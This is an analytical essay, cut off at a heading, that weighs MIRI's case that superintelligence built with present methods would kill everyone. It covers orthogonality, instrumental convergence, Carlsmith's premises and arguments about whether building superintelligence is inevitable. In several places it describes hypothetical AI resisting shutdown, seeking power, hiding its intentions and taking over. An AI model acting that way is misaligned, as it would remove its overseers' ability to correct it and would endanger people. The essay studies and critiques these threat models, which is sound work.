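*Orthogonality*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, uses the example of making tiny titanium cubes to argue that a machine could pursue a goal with no further purpose behind it. Someone who had to sell cubes to feed a family could work out how to make as many as possible, and would not stop just because cubes are boring. The same calculations could control a machine's actions directly, without a reason like feeding a family. Such a machine might get full marks in an ethics exam, because it could work out which action was morally best, but the answer need not affect what it did.

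The orthogonality thesis is convincing as a claim about what is possible, but it does not show what is likely. Bostrom notes that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy, and the book's website likewise says that it has no bearing on which goals are easy to instil. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form, that an agent devoted to making paperclips is possible, from a strong form, that such an agent need not be twisted or inefficient. Neither form describes what training produces. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* says that supporters of the extinction argument sometimes treat the possibility of unfriendly AI as if it were a probability.

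So the argument needs a separate claim about training. Developers use an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the network behaves as they want, rather than writing its goals themselves, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour in training. MIRI compares this with natural selection, which favoured only passing on genes but produced people who like sweet and fatty food. Those tastes once led people to good nutrition and now lead them to junk food. According to Hanson's (2025) summary of the book's version in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, you can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing that evolution or training shaped it.

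Researchers call the problem of choosing a safe goal outer alignment, and the problem of getting a chosen goal into a system inner alignment. MIRI's staff consider inner alignment more fundamental. They think developers are a long way from being able to give a system a goal they choose, even a careless one, whereas the genie in the story of the careless wish at least grants what the person asked for.

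Testing is of limited help. MIRI argues that you can't learn whether someone would abuse great power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. The book describes a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to resist correction, and "after", when it could kill everyone. Developers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work on the first try after it.

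All this supports the claim that present methods are unreliable. The book makes the stronger claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", but unreliable methods may still succeed. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, accepts that superintelligence could defeat humanity and that nobody should build it, but is less persuaded that it would certainly choose to attack or fail to serve its makers. To conclude that everyone dies because developers cannot count on success, one has to show that nearly every likely failure is deadly.

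### Why most goals would lead to conflict

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", which *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His best-known example, from *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot whose goal is to play chess. It can't play while it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. It also has reasons to copy itself onto other machines, acquire resources and protect its goal from changes.

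The argument holds only if the robot understands its situation. Stockfish plays superb chess but does not resist being closed, because it represents only the board. Carlsmith makes the same point about the Go program AlphaGo. His argument covers only systems with what he calls strategic awareness, which model the world well enough to recognize what they would gain from power over people.

In his talk, Omohundro called self-improvement "in some sense a force of nature" and thought it hopeless to try to prevent it, which sounds deterministic. But he also urged people to design AI systems carefully, and his definition of a drive allows that someone could counteract it. *AI prediction case study 5* divides his thesis into a weak claim, that a typical AI design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. He gave strong evidence for the weak claim, according to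 the case study, but the extinction argument needs the strong one.

Bostrom states the idea more carefully in his instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve something else. Bostrom argues that several such goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources.

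"Many agents" and "a wide range of situations" leave room for exceptions, and several of Bostrom's exceptions are social. An agent that arrives late may find that equally powerful rivals already hold the resources. One that needs partners may change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so averts trouble and so helps with most goals in modern societies. People file largely because a tax office will pursue them if they don't, so his example also shows that institutions can create an instrumental goal.

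Bostrom allows that people might arrange incentives so that a machine could best achieve its goal by promoting human welfare. But he warns that its behaviour would change as soon as it expected to do better by destroying humanity. Tax enforcement likewise restrains only people who cannot easily escape it, so whether incentives would restrain a superintelligence depends largely on whether it could win a fight against humanity.

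MIRI gives several reasons why such a system would kill people rather than ignore them. People need air, water, sunlight and food, which the system could put to other uses. They might also build a second superintelligence with different goals. Even if people posed no threat to the system, its industry could expand so fast that waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable.

Some optimists cite comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains from trading with someone weaker. MIRI answers that this fails when the stronger side would gain more by overpowering the weaker one, as when people got cars and turned surplus horses into glue instead of continuing to trade with them. This answers the economic point but assumes that the machine would place no value on people for their own sake. On the book's website, one imaginary bird argues that a wealthy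 alien civilisation could easily spare a tiny fraction of its resources for things the birds value. Another replies that the aliens would not care about those things at all. Whether this would also be true of an AI trained on human writing depends on what training does, so the fourth premise relies heavily on the third.

### Who would win

MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than people. They would get about two hundred years of thinking time each week. MIRI expects them to defeat humanity for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century. It acknowledges that experiments take time however fast the experimenter thinks, but expects a superintelligence to plan each test carefully and to favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which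 work quickly. The superintelligence would hide its intentions until it was ready, and might try many methods of attack at once.

The comparison with a modern army works only if the superintelligence gets hold of physical means. A modern army has factories and supply lines behind it, and a single modern physicist sent back to the eleventh century would probably lose. MIRI's staff answer that developers could make a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground without a network connection, but it would then be useless, and people are building AI because they want it to change the world. This is a reasonable prediction about what people will do, and it makes the fifth premise partly a claim about society.

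The book's fictional account of a takeover contains similar assumptions. *Book Review* identifies three difficult steps in it: the AI's many copies work together, it gains a substantial lead over other AI systems, and nobody works out what is happening in time to organise a response. The reviewer doubts that changing these steps would save anyone. Competition between several superintelligences, for example, might be just as bad for people.

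### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how superintelligence would kill everyone. In a passage that Quirk quotes, they note that anyone can predict that an ice cube dropped into hot water will melt, though nobody can calculate where each of its molecules will be ten minutes later. Similarly, a person who buys one lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, though nobody knows which numbers will come up. They conclude that "pathways are harder to predict than endpoints", and that extinction is easy to predict even though its date and method are not.

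This reasoning is sound when nearly all the likely paths lead to the same end. Anyone using it has to show this in each case, which is easy for the ice. Melting a 20-gram cube already at 0°C takes about 6,700 joules. A glass holding 200 grams of water at 80°C gives up about 67,000 joules as it cools to 0°C, ten times what the cube needs, so the cube melts whichever way the molecules move. In a spoonful of cool water, most of the cube would remain when the water reached 0°C, even though the molecules' paths would be just as hard to calculate. The prediction is based on the amount of heat, and the complexity of the paths is no evidence for it.

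MIRI compares AI to a lottery in which most of the tickets humanity could draw would be losing ones. A lottery player can expect to lose because the draw is random and almost every ticket loses, but training does not pick goals at random from all the possible ones. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, segyges uses a phone's autocorrect to show why counting possibilities can mislead. There are far too many possible corrections to check one by one, yet autocorrect does better than chance because it does not choose among them at random. The risk depends on how likely training is to produce a deadly goal, and the number of deadly goals one could imagine does not settle that. MIRI tries to fill this gap with a comparison to evolution, and its argument depends much more on that comparison than on the lottery.

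Chess provides a third kind of evidence. People can predict that Stockfish will beat them, even though they can't predict its moves, because it has beaten so many other players. There is no comparable record of superintelligences fighting humanity.

MIRI also says that only one of the many methods of attack would have to work. Suppose there are twenty, each with a 10% chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

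1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

Suppose that all twenty methods require control of a well-equipped laboratory, and the system has a 50% chance of getting one. Its overall chance of success cannot exceed 50%, however many methods it tries. A critic therefore weakens the argument most by finding something that all the takeover stories require and that people could withhold.

Quirk objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention a counterexample to such certainty, as a source of hope. Vesna Vulović survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her. Bostrom's prediction was more modest. He thought one could predict which instrumental goals a superintelligence would pursue, but not its particular actions.

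### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It has the same core as MIRI's argument but includes more of the social conditions among its premises. He discusses systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, and that make plans and have strategic awareness. He argues that, by 2070:

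1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
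5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the whole is a product:

P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5)

Carlsmith gives rough probabilities for the premises, and a reader who disagrees about one can see what difference it makes.

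Carlsmith's second premise is explicitly social. He gives reasons for doubting it: tasks such as translation don't seem to need a system that plans, and the danger itself might lead companies to prefer other designs. The third premise depends on what buyers find attractive, although it looks technical. Stricter buyers would reject some systems that careless ones would deploy. Even his definition of an advanced system depends on circumstances, because the abilities that bring power change with society and technology.

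His argument also requires less than MIRI's. It concludes only that people would lose power, whether or not they die, and many separate systems seeking power could together cause this without any one of them taking over. His argument could therefore hold even if MIRI's does not. But including social premises does not show that society would make much difference. The second premise is social, but if the incentives to deploy these systems are overwhelming in every country, it is true everywhere.

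### Where society enters

For each premise, the table shows whether MIRI treats social context as irrelevant, states it, or leaves it unstated. The last row gives a condition on MIRI's overall forecast.

| MIRI's premise or condition | Role of social context | Closest premise in Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not stop at human ability | Unstated: investors keep paying for larger computers | 1, possible and affordable |
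| Solving long problems brings goals | Irrelevant to what long tasks require; stated in that companies want such systems | 2, incentives |
| Present training does not reliably instil intended goals | Stated: laboratories do not take the problem seriously enough | 3, difficulty of building safe systems |
| Most goals favour resources and freedom from interference | Irrelevant, since this applies to almost any goal; Bostrom makes exceptions for rivals and partners | 4, harmful power-seeking |
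| A superintelligence would win | Irrelevant who builds it; stated in passing that people give it access; unstated that defenders lack AI of similar power | 5, permanent loss of power |
| No government halts development | Stated | None; incentives cover part of it |

An unstated condition may still be safe to assume. For instance, investors may well keep paying for larger computers. The table shows where a change in society could affect the argument, but not how likely that change is or whether it would be enough.

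### What the argument does not claim

Critics often attack the claim that superintelligence always kills, leaving out that the argument is limited to present methods, or that MIRI makes it conditional on governments not halting development. According to Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that research will "inevitably" produce superintelligent machines, which will "inevitably" kill everyone. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* also leaves out the limit to present methods. Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book for not offering the option of building more slowly or building something else. That criticism is fair to the extent that they want even companies founded for safety to shut down, but MIRI's staff do want a long delay to leave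 time for finding safer methods.

Yudkowsky and Soares are partly to blame for the confusion, because the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, omits the condition that superintelligence is built with present methods. MIRI's essay also omits this condition when it repeats the title as an unqualified claim. *Book Review* restores the condition in brackets and adds "probably" before "dies".

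The phrase "anything like" makes the limit vague. If someone built a superintelligence and people survived, a defender could always say that the methods must have been different enough. MIRI's account of what is wrong with present methods suggests a reasonable boundary, which is that the claim covers any system that developers grow through training without being able to choose or check its goals. A method that let developers do both would fall outside the claim, even if it used neural networks. Faster chips or a larger training budget alone would not take a system outside it.

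## Is superintelligence assumed to be inevitable?

MIRI's forecast of extinction applies only if governments do not halt development, so it matters whether they could. The building claim implies they could not, because someone would build superintelligence whatever governments did. Some people believe this, and the fullest argument for it comes from people who look forward to the result.

### The argument that the path is fixed

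Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that physical limits and economic incentives have already largely fixed the future of civilisation. In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

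Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work, and their essay is about AI that replaces workers, not superintelligence. But AI that could do every job could also do AI research, so anyone who accepts their argument for full automation will probably accept it for superintelligence too. They nearly reverse Yudkowsky and Soares's views, since they think nobody can prevent the technology and people should be glad of it.

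The argument starts from the fact that inventions depend on earlier ones. For example, nobody could make a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses. Heilbroner made the same point. But even if inventions must come in a fixed order, nobody has to make the next one. Barnett and colleagues therefore offer historical evidence that people do make it, soon after it becomes possible.

Some of this evidence comes from simultaneous inventions. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. AI seems to fit the pattern. Barnett and colleagues estimate from the revenue of the chipmaker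 Nvidia that enough computing power to train OpenAI's language model GPT-4 became available around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained it in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farmland, cities laid out in grids, currency, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

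The rest of the argument concerns incentives. A country can give up nuclear power fairly easily because coal, gas and dams can replace it. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and several countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. Barnett and colleagues infer that people may delay but cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They expect any country that declines advanced AI to fall far behind, an example of the competitive pressure Dafoe described.

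### How much simultaneous invention proves

Lists of simultaneous inventions leave out inventions made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% reported that someone had already beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit protein models in a shared database before they publish, more than one team was working on 2.9% of the proteins. The figure for American patents is much lower, at about 0.02%. The patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

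Clancy uses these rates to estimate what would happen if a researcher abandoned an idea. Suppose that in any year there is a 2.5% chance that somebody else publishes it. The chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is

(1 − 0.025)²⁰ ≈ 0.60

By this calculation, an abandoned idea would more likely than not still be missing two decades later. Clancy warns that the calculation assumes a constant rate and treats all ideas alike, and he finds independent discovery relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. Superintelligence is very different from an average patent because several rich companies are openly trying to build it. The low averages therefore count against a general law that inventions appear as soon as they can, but they give little reason to expect that nobody would replace a company that dropped out of AI.

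Political divisions have sometimes separated scientists for long enough to show whether each group would make the same discoveries. After the First World War began in 1914, scientists cited work from the other side far less, and the topics the two sides published on diverged more each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had hardly touched. Clancy tells of a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and found, when the Soviet Union opened up, that people there had done a lot of work on such problems.

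This does not show that anything could have happened. In a separate essay, *Are technologies inevitable*, Clancy presents the case that small accidents send technology down very different paths, then argues that this view goes too far. Clancy suggests that there may be an enormous number of possible technologies but few useful ones, and that human inventors can survey the possibilities much better than evolution can.

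The comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish is weaker than it looks. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that handcarts and wheelbarrows don't need any, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. Wheeled transport is common in Mexico City today, but it came with the Spanish conquest, which supports Dafoe's idea that rivals force technology on each other more than the idea that every society finds the same solution for itself.

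*Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier defence of the idea that technology follows a set course, concedes that convincing proof would require rerunning history with various disturbances and getting the same result each time. It cites a count of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. Cases like this are good evidence that no single inventor was necessary.

Simultaneous inventions are poor evidence about whether people could decide to stop developing a technology. Bell and Gray both wanted to make a telephone, and nobody was trying to prevent them. Such cases show what happens when one inventor drops out and the others carry on, whereas supporters of a ban on superintelligence want everyone to stop at once. A single AI company can truthfully say that its rivals would replace it if it stopped, but that does not show that companies and governments together have no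 choice.

Another problem with the GPT-4 example is that Nvidia's revenue depends on how much customers choose to spend on chips, so the "prerequisite" that became available in 2020 resulted partly from earlier choices to invest.

### When the advantage is overwhelming

Drago accuses Barnett and colleagues of narrowing their claim. They begin by arguing that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and end by arguing that people cannot forgo the ones that give a decisive advantage. He thinks the narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because a supporter can say that any technology people left alone was not very important. Their essay treats human cloning in roughly this way.

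The complaint about the general rule is fair, but judging a technology's advantage in advance would repair it. AI would easily meet that standard, since investors and governments already treat it as a source of wealth and military power. The forecast that somebody will build superintelligence if nothing restrains them is testable and looks fairly strong.

Drago has a better argument about substitutes. Solar and wind power were once too expensive to compete, and governments and investors supported them for years until they became cheap. People can therefore create a substitute for a harmful technology as well as find one, whereas Barnett and colleagues treat it as a fact about energy that several sources can do the same job. Drago wants people to create substitutes in AI too, by funding narrow scientific systems, like the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and tools that make workers more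 productive without replacing them. He co-founded a company that builds AI of this kind, so he has a commercial interest in his answer, as Barnett and colleagues do in theirs. Substitutes could provide many of the medical and economic benefits people expect from superintelligence, but it is harder to see what would substitute for a decisive military advantage.

He also argues that the AI boom depended on choices. Google published its research on the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, though keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donors who did not expect a return, and it released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect the product to succeed. These examples make it plausible that AI could have arrived considerably later, but they don't show that it would never have arrived.

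Mechanize calls full automation inevitable but recruits engineers to bring it about. Drago thinks the recruiting undermines the claim, and compares the founders to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. But a person can consistently work to hasten something that would happen anyway, and Barnett and colleagues want the cures and the wealth sooner. Their position does imply that people control the timing, which could determine whether anyone survives. MIRI's staff think researchers might find safer methods in a few generations, so people might survive superintelligence built in 2130 but not in 2030.

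Competition also depends on what the competitors think they would win. A race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma if the winner gains lasting power, because each side then does better by going ahead whatever the other does. If the machine would kill everyone, including its builders, neither side has anything to win. *On Inevitability* (2026), a blog essay, applies this argument to the United States and China, whose governments disagree about a great deal but share an interest in not destroying themselves.

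Trust would still be a problem. A government that believed its rival would build superintelligence regardless would expect to save nobody by holding back, and might go ahead in the hope that its own version would be safer. For both to stop, each would need to believe in the danger and be able to check that the other had stopped. The more firmly governments believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, the less reason they would have to race for it, so belief in the outcome claim could help to make the building claim false.

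### A conjecture with a condition

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) makes a more careful claim about the long run, called the technological completion conjecture. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. Research priorities affect when these capabilities arrive and in what order. But even if people neglect a technology, general progress in knowledge and instruments should eventually make it so easy to develop that a small effort succeeds.

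Bostrom explains that the conjecture could be false in two ways. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though science continued. An example of the second would be a successful permanent ban on superintelligence while the rest of science advanced. But the conjecture is compatible with a ban that lasts a century, which might be enough if researchers used the time to find safer methods.

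Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not determine how people will use it, or whether they will. The effects may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and cultures, and on chance. People have a lot of choice about how to use most technologies. For example, a state can own a weapon for decades without firing it. They may have much less choice with superintelligence, because on MIRI's account just running the system could be enough to lose control of it.

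Bostrom's later "vulnerable world" hypothesis, which *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes, is also conditional. It holds that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semianarchic default condition". The second condition concerns how people govern themselves, so a reader who ignores both conditions would mistake a warning about institutions for an unconditional prediction.

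Bostrom doesn't date either of his claims, and many arguments about inevitability go wrong because their timing is unclear. According to *On Inevitability*, the word "inevitable" covers the whole future, in which almost anything may happen, so people can slide from "eventually" to "now". For example, the fact that everyone dies eventually is not a reason to die today. The essay proposes attaching a number of years to each claim, so that "10-inevitable" would mean inevitable within ten years.

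A little arithmetic shows why the number matters. Let h be the chance that someone builds superintelligence in a given year, if nobody has built it before. If h stays the same, the chance that someone builds it within n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If h is 10%, to take an illustrative figure, the chance is about 65% after ten years and more than 99% after fifty. If an international agreement reduced h to 1%, again for illustration, the chance would be about 10% after ten years and 40% after fifty, and would take about three centuries to reach 95%. Someone could call superintelligence inevitable in both cases, but most people now alive would probably see it in the first case and might well not in the second.

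An unlimited future does not guarantee that superintelligence will be built. If the chance were 10% in the first decade and halved in each decade after that, as inspection improved and people lost interest, the total could never exceed 20%, because 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on adds up to 20. The claim that superintelligence will eventually be built is therefore justified only if there is reason to think the pressure to build it would persist.

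### Whether the warnings assume it

Müller and Spielkamp object that people who talk about superintelligence start by suggesting it may exist one day and soon treat its arrival as a premise of policy that constrains every other decision. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's grants for research on aligning superhuman AI, and the Alignment Project, an international research programme backed by the British government. In their view, people now argue about how to align superintelligence with human values instead of asking what kinds of AI they want. Müller and Spielkamp would rather treat superintelligence as "one policy outcome that may be promoted or avoided".

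This criticism has some merit. *On Inevitability*, which takes extinction very seriously, similarly complains that many AI safety organisations start from the premise that superhuman AI will arrive within a few years and then try to make it go well, so they may never ask whether to prevent it. But people can prepare for something without assuming it is certain, as they do when they insure their houses against fire.

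Some of Müller and Spielkamp's examples of determinism fit better than others. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the long-term effects of AI, as writing that present trends would have to "effectively grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. This claim is about what follows if the trends continue, and someone who believes it can still think that governments could stop them. In a footnote, they list Yudkowsky's 2023 article for *Time* as a pessimistic kind of determinism. The headline was a call to shut AI development down. Yudkowsky was treating superintelligence as an outcome that policy can avoid, as Müller and Spielkamp recommend.

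In a Noema essay, James O'Sullivan of University College Cork examines who gains from the belief that superintelligence is inevitable. In what he calls "the manufacture of inevitability", executives present general AI as a natural force, investors fund it because it seems near, researchers follow the money, and governments hold back from regulating their national champions. Other approaches to AI are underfunded. The prediction then comes true because it attracted the resources, and anyone who asks whether to build the technology at all seems out of touch.

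AI companies' predictions could be right even though the companies benefit from making them. O'Sullivan also notes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, but this is weaker evidence now that AI has gone in about five years from barely writing a coherent sentence to carrying out cyberattacks by itself. The account of self-fulfilling predictions is more useful. If it is right, superintelligence depends on investors, researchers and officials continuing to believe in it, and the claim that it will inevitably be built is false. O'Sullivan's argument is therefore best read as an explanation of how a social process can seem inevitable to the people involved in it.

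Oldenburg and Papyshev tried to examine such beliefs more systematically. They treated the texts by MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR as representative of three whole camps. They compared the texts on four dimensions: the future each describes, its view of social order and values, its view of science and technology, and how much it leaves to human agency.

On the last dimension, they found determinism in every text. The table lists the expected result in each text and what could change it, with Barnett and colleagues added for comparison.

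| Text | Expected result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's essay | Human extinction | A worldwide halt to development |
| Andreessen's manifesto | Growing prosperity through technology and markets | Regulation and central control |
| DAIR's research philosophy | AI that entrenches existing inequality | Research led by communities, and a redistribution of power |
| Barnett and colleagues | Full automation of work | Nothing, though people could delay it |

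In the first three rows, people can still change the result. Oldenburg and Papyshev also treat the outcome they warn about as avoidable, since they argue that deterministic thinking will narrow governments' options unless policymakers reject it. Only the last row contains the claim that superintelligence will be built, and calling all four texts deterministic hides that difference.

The study also uses only one text per camp, so it cannot show how much people within a camp disagree, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call the result a snapshot. They set out to investigate how the three groups "construct AI's future as inevitable", so they had partly assumed the finding before they read the texts. They also find deterministic assumptions in the AI policies of the European Union, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China, but leave open how such ideas reach policymakers. Their comparison is more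 informative about the camps' remedies, which reflect disagreement about who should decide. MIRI looks to international agreements, Andreessen to entrepreneurs and DAIR to communities.

People who campaign for a halt reply to all these charges that their campaign would be pointless if they believed superintelligence was certain to be built. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who made modern AI possible. The statement shows that many of those most afraid of superintelligence regard building it as a choice, though it doesn't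 show whether a prohibition would work.

### Technologies that people have held back

Human cloning is the usual example of successful restraint. Scientists in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries have banned cloning human babies, and nobody has credibly shown that a cloned baby exists. Barnett and colleagues accept that this looks like a genuine counterexample, but answer that a clone takes decades to grow up, so cloning would give no country a quick advantage. They add that one generation is a short time over which to test restraint.

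Cloning was probably easy to resist. Few people wanted it, many found it repugnant, and the risk to the child was obvious. Superintelligence has far more money behind it. Even so, thirty years is a long time in AI, and a delay that long would be a great success for people who want time to find safer methods.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they give their owners an immediate advantage. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, unless efforts to stop their spread succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. Sweden and Switzerland both considered building bombs and decided against it. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite its poverty, which suggests that many countries without them could have done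 the same. A treaty, inspections, American promises to defend allies and diplomatic pressure all seem to have helped limit the spread.

Kennedy's forecast that twenty countries would have the bomb by 1975 was conditional, which is easy to forget. It would have been wrong as an unconditional prediction, but it may have correctly described what would have happened without the effort to prevent it.

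The nuclear record is less encouraging for a ban on superintelligence than it looks. Limiting nuclear weapons to nine countries counts as a partial success, but if MIRI is right, even one superintelligence anywhere would be too many. A ban would have to work everywhere for as long as present methods of building AI remained the only ones. However, it could apply to everyone equally because nobody has superintelligence yet, whereas the nuclear treaties had to let the existing powers keep their weapons, which other countries resented.

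Much also depends on how easily a government can see and control what goes into a technology. Encryption escaped American controls because anyone could copy software and send it abroad. Building a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which is difficult to make and fairly difficult to hide. AI resembles both, because a trained model is a file that a thief can copy, but training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. *On Inevitability* asks, "How can the inevitable be so centralized?" It says that just two companies, both in the same city, lead the field, and that they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance it slightly.

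Even counting other American and Chinese developers, a government would have to watch only a small number of organisations, though that number may grow. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the cost of reaching a given level of ability, so a limit that inspectors could enforce today by watching a few large data centres might later require them to watch many smaller ones. The concentration of developers makes restraint possible for a while, but the longer governments wait, the harder it becomes to refute the claim that superintelligence will be built.

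### Restraint by the AI companies

AI companies have sometimes delayed releasing finished systems. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model, but withheld the largest version until November because it feared that people would misuse it. Two young computer scientists published a replica in August. According to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. It released the model in March 2023, after months of safety testing.

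These delays show that competition does not always force a company to release a system as soon as it can. They are weak evidence against the building claim, because OpenAI had already built both models and went on to build stronger ones. Barnett and colleagues expect barriers to delay the stream, so they would predict a delay of some months. The replica of GPT-2 also fits their view that others will step in when one company holds back.

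In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever also suggested restraint that would bind their competitors. They wrote that the leading developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year, and they wanted an international body to inspect the most powerful projects, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. But they thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of superintelligence. They cited its enormous benefits, its falling cost and the growing number of groups trying to build it, and they regarded it as part of the path technology is already on.

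The proposal is hard to reconcile with the view that companies have no choice, although it was not an agreement and concerned the pace of progress rather than whether to build superintelligence at all. The three men were leading one of the companies that competition supposedly compels, and they were asking their competitors to accept common rules. One would expect this if each company feels unable to slow down alone but thinks that all of them could slow down together.

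Given the money, the rivalry and the speed of recent progress, it is reasonable to think that somebody will build superintelligence if present incentives continue. The usual error is to treat what is likely under present incentives as unavoidable. To be inevitable, superintelligence would have to be built in every social context that people could bring about, including one in which the American and Chinese governments both believe the warnings and inspect each other's data centres. Barnett and colleagues' examples of failed restraint do not cover that case. Owners of printing presses, industrial machinery, encryption and even nuclear weapons could expect to be better off for having them, and none of the developers expected to die simply because the technology worked.

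## Does it matter who builds the system, and how?

MIRI's staff think that if someone built superintelligence with methods like today's, it would make hardly any difference whether the developer was careful or careless, or wanted to help humanity or to rule it. They reject the idea that it would be enough for the "right" people to build it before the "wrong" ones.

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would always kill everyone and one with safe goals never would. The chance of survival with a given developer d is then the chance that d's system ends up with safe goals:

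P(survival | d) = P(safe goals | d)

With ε set at 0.05, the outcome claim holds over a range of developers if each has at most a 5% chance of avoiding extinction, even if some have a much better chance than others. If a careless company had a 0.1% chance and a careful one had 4%, care would improve the odds fortyfold, but extinction would still be at least 96% likely with either. A critic must therefore show that care could raise the chance well above a few percent, not just that it helps.

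### Why good intentions might not be enough

A developer's intentions can affect a system's goals only through training. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that researchers design only a learning algorithm, which he compares to designing the principle of evolution. The algorithm produces a network that nobody fully understands. A kind developer and a cruel one would run much the same algorithm, and neither could write a goal into the network or check afterwards which goal it had.

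In one of the main current training methods, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. MIRI's staff expect this to fail once a system proposes plans too complicated for the raters to understand, even if the raters mean well. They compare it to training a tiger not to eat you, where the tiger learns which behaviour leads to which result but does not come to care whether you live. Developers could reject systems that show dangerous reasoning, but training might then favour systems whose dangerous reasoning is harder to detect.

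Developers admit that their systems do not always turn out as intended. *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have, warns that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

The determinist argument gives good support to the claim that benevolence is not enough, but weaker support to the claim that a developer's practices don't matter. Two companies using the same algorithm can choose different training material and tests, and one may be willing to stop development when the other is not. A greedy company might also be more careful than a well-meaning one.

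### The premise about seriousness

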